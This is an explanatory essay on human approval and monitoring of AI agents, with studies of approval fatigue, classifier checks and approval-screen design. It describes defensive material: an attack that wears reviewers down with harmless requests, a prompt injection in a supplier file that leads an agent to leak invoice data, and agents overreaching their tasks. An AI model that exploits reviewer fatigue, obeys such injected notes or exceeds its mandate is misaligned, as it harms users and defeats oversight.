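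Hospitals risk losing information at every change of shift, when one doctor hands patients over to the next. I-PASS is a standard format for that conversation, and most of it has an obvious equivalent in the reimbursement:

| Part of I-PASS | Between doctors | Between the patient's agent and the hospital's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | How much harm a mistaken claim could do |
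| Patient summary | What has happened and what the plan is | The appointment and the patient's own words |
| Action list | What the next doctor has to do | Confirm the treatment and file one claim |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, and what to do then | If the invoice is over 120 euros, ask before filing |
| Synthesis by receiver | The next doctor repeats the main points back | The hospital's agent sends back the claim it intends to file |

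*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) tested I-PASS in the children's wards of nine North American hospitals. The researchers measured errors for six months, trained junior doctors to use I-PASS over the next six, and then measured errors again during the same months of the following year. Nurses searched the records for possible errors, and two doctors classified each one without knowing whether it came from before or after the training.

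Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harmful events fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. Unpreventable harm stayed about the same, as expected if the handoffs caused the improvement. The conversations still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

The study had no comparison group without the training, so other changes during those 18 months may have contributed to the drop in errors. Errors fell significantly in six of the nine hospitals, but mistakes with medication, the largest category, hardly changed. The doctors also received workshops, feedback from senior staff and a publicity campaign, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the format itself.

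A later study also measured handoff quality separately from patient outcomes. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 written handoffs. Eighteen months after the training, eight of the nine elements it looked for were still better than before, but it found no significant change in readmissions or in the complications it tracked.

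I-PASS was tested with doctors, so the results don't show that it would reduce mistakes between agents. The most promising part to borrow is the last, where the receiver repeats the task back. A language model can repeat an instruction perfectly and then do something else, so the hospital's agent should send back the actual claim it is about to file. The patient's agent could then see "Thursday" in the claim and stop the filing.

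### What people rely on besides the rules

| Human procedure | Counterpart between agents | What the human version also relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Maker-checker | A separate program checks the claim before payment | Fear of blame if a fraud gets through |
| Signing limit | A maximum amount in the grant and a shared counter | A manager's memory of earlier payments |
| Limits on further delegation | A count of the remaining handoffs | The reputation of the person the principal chose |
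| I-PASS | Fixed fields and a read-back of the planned action | A doctor's memory of the patient, and a colleague to phone |

Software can apply a limit without memory if it has a reliable counter. Memory is more useful for facts that no rule mentions. A hospital clerk might remember that a patient's employer pays for the Thursday sessions. An agent that starts each task with only a short message won't know this unless someone has put it in the record.

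A clerk who approves a false invoice can lose a job or a professional licence, and knowing this makes most clerks careful. An agent has neither to lose, so any penalty has to fall on the organisation that runs it, such as a hospital. That gives the hospital a reason to test its agent properly, but it doesn't make the agent check a particular claim more carefully.

A second checker is also less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two employees with different experience may notice different things, while two copies of one model may misread an invoice in the same way. Srinivasan and colleagues found that reviews between agents running the same model did not reliably correct unsafe work. A checking agent is more useful when it has evidence that the first agent lacked, such as the original invoice.

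### What 1,053 testers let through

Many companies treat human approval as the safest check and have their agents ask before each risky action. Anthropic tested how well this works in Claude Code by comparing people with auto mode's classifier.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no damage.

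The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that it had allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

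Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

People also caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, well below their overall rate. Many of the same commands were apparently difficult for both, so a person was a poor backup for the classifier on this task.

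The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the most likely explanation for the drop in the testers' refusals, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have worked differently from those who saw the dangerous command early.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and was about to make auto mode its default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in an artificial codebase, where a mistake would not harm them, whereas a developer whose own files are at risk may read more carefully. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands. A system that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little unless it is considered together with the classifier's low false-alarm rate in Anthropic's March tests.

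Anthropic also analyzed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the harm, and people who use auto mode may do different work from people who don't.

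A permission prompt requires a person to notice danger and to decide whether to grant authority, and the experiment tested only one of these jobs. A classifier can take over much of the work of noticing danger, but the authority still has to come from the principal.

### Do other studies find approval fatigue?

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving a lot of them. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for it among people who review code that AI agents submit to public software projects. They followed 400 regular reviewers through 11,429 reviews in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell from 1.01 in reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their latest tenth.

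The agents' code may have improved, because their makers updated them during the year, and Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents' submissions also did not get smaller. Reviewers who became more willing to approve also tended to cut back on comments, which fits fatigue better than growing confidence in careful reviews, but doesn't prove that fatigue was the cause.

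People can approve too much even in a short session. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Yan compared three ways of handling permission:

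| How permission worked | Average number of prompts | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person set four rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules did worst because most people chose not to decide in advance. They could set each kind of action, such as spending money, to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The agent then asked about 199 overreaching actions, and people approved 133 of them. Yan recruited some of this group separately after the initial random assignment, so part of the difference may come from the people rather than the rules.

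Some of these approvals weren't mistakes, because Yan counted any action outside the original task as overreach, and users are free to extend a task. When people had to approve every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many probably wanted it to. More worryingly, 35% let it read their private messages, which the day's tasks didn't require.

Yan's participants still did much better than Anthropic's testers, who refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions instead of computer commands, and more than a third of the requests they saw were overreaching. Each of Anthropic's testers saw one bad request among many routine ones, which is closer to everyday use and makes it harder to stay alert.

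Unclear prompts make approval fatigue worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do.

Fatigue also makes past approvals an unreliable guide to what someone wants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

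*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted their agents more often, so experience doesn't always make people passive. These users may have stopped checking every step and started paying closer attention to the few that look wrong. The same document warns of attacks designed to wear reviewers down. For example, an attacker could send a long run of harmless requests before the harmful one.

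### Where should a person decide?

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and finds that sending every action to a person for approval can be less safe than sending only some. This result comes from a calculation, not an experiment with people.

Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, 4 of them dangerous, and software passes 10 to a person, including 3 of the dangerous ones. A fresh reviewer who catches 17% of dangerous requests, like Anthropic's testers early in a session, would stop about 0.5 on average. If the person reviews all 100 and the catch rate drops to an average of 10%, they would stop only 0.4. The advantage disappears if the software passes on fewer than 3 of the dangerous requests.

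How often users say no also depends on what they are asked to approve. Claude Code can show the user a plan before it starts work, and according to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This difference doesn't prove that people are better at spotting danger in plans. Most single actions are harmless, so a low rejection rate may be right, and a user can reject a plan just because another approach seems better.

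Users are qualified to choose between approaches. The patient may not know whether a particular request to the insurer's server is safe, but if the plan is "Claim 95 euros for Thursday's physiotherapy" and the session was on a different day, the patient can see the mistake at once. This is another reason to ask the patient about the plan early and leave routine look-ups to software.

One approval at the start isn't enough if the task changes, such as when the invoice turns out to be for 135 euros. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compares confirmations during a task with the common practice of showing the user the result only after the agent finishes. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks, but this preference doesn't show that they caught more errors.

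The person should also have more choices than yes and no. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, one of the systems described in the *Singapore Consensus*, can return control to a person, who changes the details before the action runs. The patient could then correct "Thursday" to "Tuesday" instead of refusing the claim and hoping the agent understands why. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. Otherwise, an agent that has been refused may try to reach the same result another way.

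Organisations can use some older methods to keep human reviewers alert. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. For example, an insurer could add a false 400-euro claim to a clerk's queue each week, provided that its payment system could never pay it. The paper also suggests moving people between tasks before they tire, and recommends that nobody oversee an agent whose output benefits them, which is the same principle as separation of duties.

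### What the person needs to see

Even an alert reviewer can't judge an action from its last step alone. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A malicious note in a supplier's file leads the agent to copy all the raw invoice data into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, and the request doesn't show what the report contains.

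They tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers, with 20 people for each version. Every participant judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
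| The user's original instruction and a full log of events as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it better seemed to help further, but with so few participants, the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took about twice as long to read it as the short description. People are unlikely to spend 33 seconds on each of 100 routine prompts, which is another reason to ask for approval less often.

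The organised screen's accuracy depends on the software that writes it. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what the agent does and traces which files went into which others, without relying on the agent's own account. In tests, it detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported that it lacked enough evidence to judge the other six. If the monitor misses a step, the person may approve the action with more confidence than before, so the screen should link each statement to its evidence and show any gaps.

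For the 135-euro claim, a screen based on these principles might look like this:

```
You asked:      "claim back my physio"
The agent will: file one claim with your insurer
Appointment:    Tuesday, physiotherapy   [see calendar]
Amount:         135 euros                [see invoice]
                15 euros above your limit of 120
Paid to:        your account ending 208
Not checked:    whether anyone has already paid this invoice
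```

The patient doesn't have to remember the original request to compare the action with it. The last line raises a question that the patient may be able to answer when the software can't.

### Turning a human approval into evidence

A good decision by the patient is of little use to the insurer if the hospital's agent can attach it to another claim. Engineers have long known of a related problem, called "what you see is what you sign", in which a screen shows one transaction while the computer signs another. European payment rules address part of this problem by requiring the code that confirms a payment to work only for a specific amount and payee.

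The Authority Protocol, which Blackburn and colleagues designed for ChainIT, extends this to every important detail of a transaction. Applied to the 135-euro claim, it would work roughly like this:

1. Software writes the claim in a fixed format, including the amount, the recipient's bank account and an expiry time, and computes a hash of it.
2. It reserves the 135 euros, so that no other claim can use the same money while the patient is deciding.
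3. It shows the patient those details. The patient proves who they are, for example with a fingerprint, and approves that hash.
4. It checks again that the relevant permissions are still valid, in case something changed while the patient was deciding.
5. It issues a credential that works once, only for that hash, and expires within seconds or minutes.
6. Just before payment, the payment software computes the hash again from the instruction it is about to send. If the two hashes differ, it refuses.

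If a criminal changes the bank account after the patient has approved the claim, the new details produce a different hash, so the approval no longer applies and the process has to start again. This protects against a common fraud in which someone poses as a supplier and sends new bank details.

The same rules apply to payments that no agent has touched. In the example of the finance director, one authority record sets limits for both the director and a purchasing agent:

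| | Finance director | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay without anyone else's approval | Up to $25,000 | Up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month, to approved cloud suppliers |
| Above that | Up to $100,000 with a second approver | Can prepare a payment but not make it |
| Can delegate further | Yes, within narrower limits | No |

When the agent prepares a $50,000 payment to a new supplier, the director and a second person must each approve the same hash. A single click can approve a batch of payments only if the approval covers each one individually. These approvals leave the agent's limit at $5,000, whereas the "don't ask again" button in many programs turns one approval into permission for later actions.

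The approvers also need authority, so the record should show who approved the payment and what gave that person the right to approve it.

Disputes are easier to investigate when people and agents use the same record, because one history runs from the original grant to the payment. But the Authority Protocol is a vendor's design, and Blackburn and colleagues report no results from real use. They acknowledge that the protocol can't stop two approvers from colluding or protect someone who believes a false invoice.

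It can't detect approval fatigue either. If the patient taps "approve" without reading the request, the signature is still genuine and the hash still matches, so the insurer can't tell that the patient barely considered the decision. The approval software could save a copy of the screen and record how long the patient spent on it and how many requests they had already answered that day. If the patient approved a large payment in two seconds after answering 50 other requests, the insurer would have good reason to phone them before paying.
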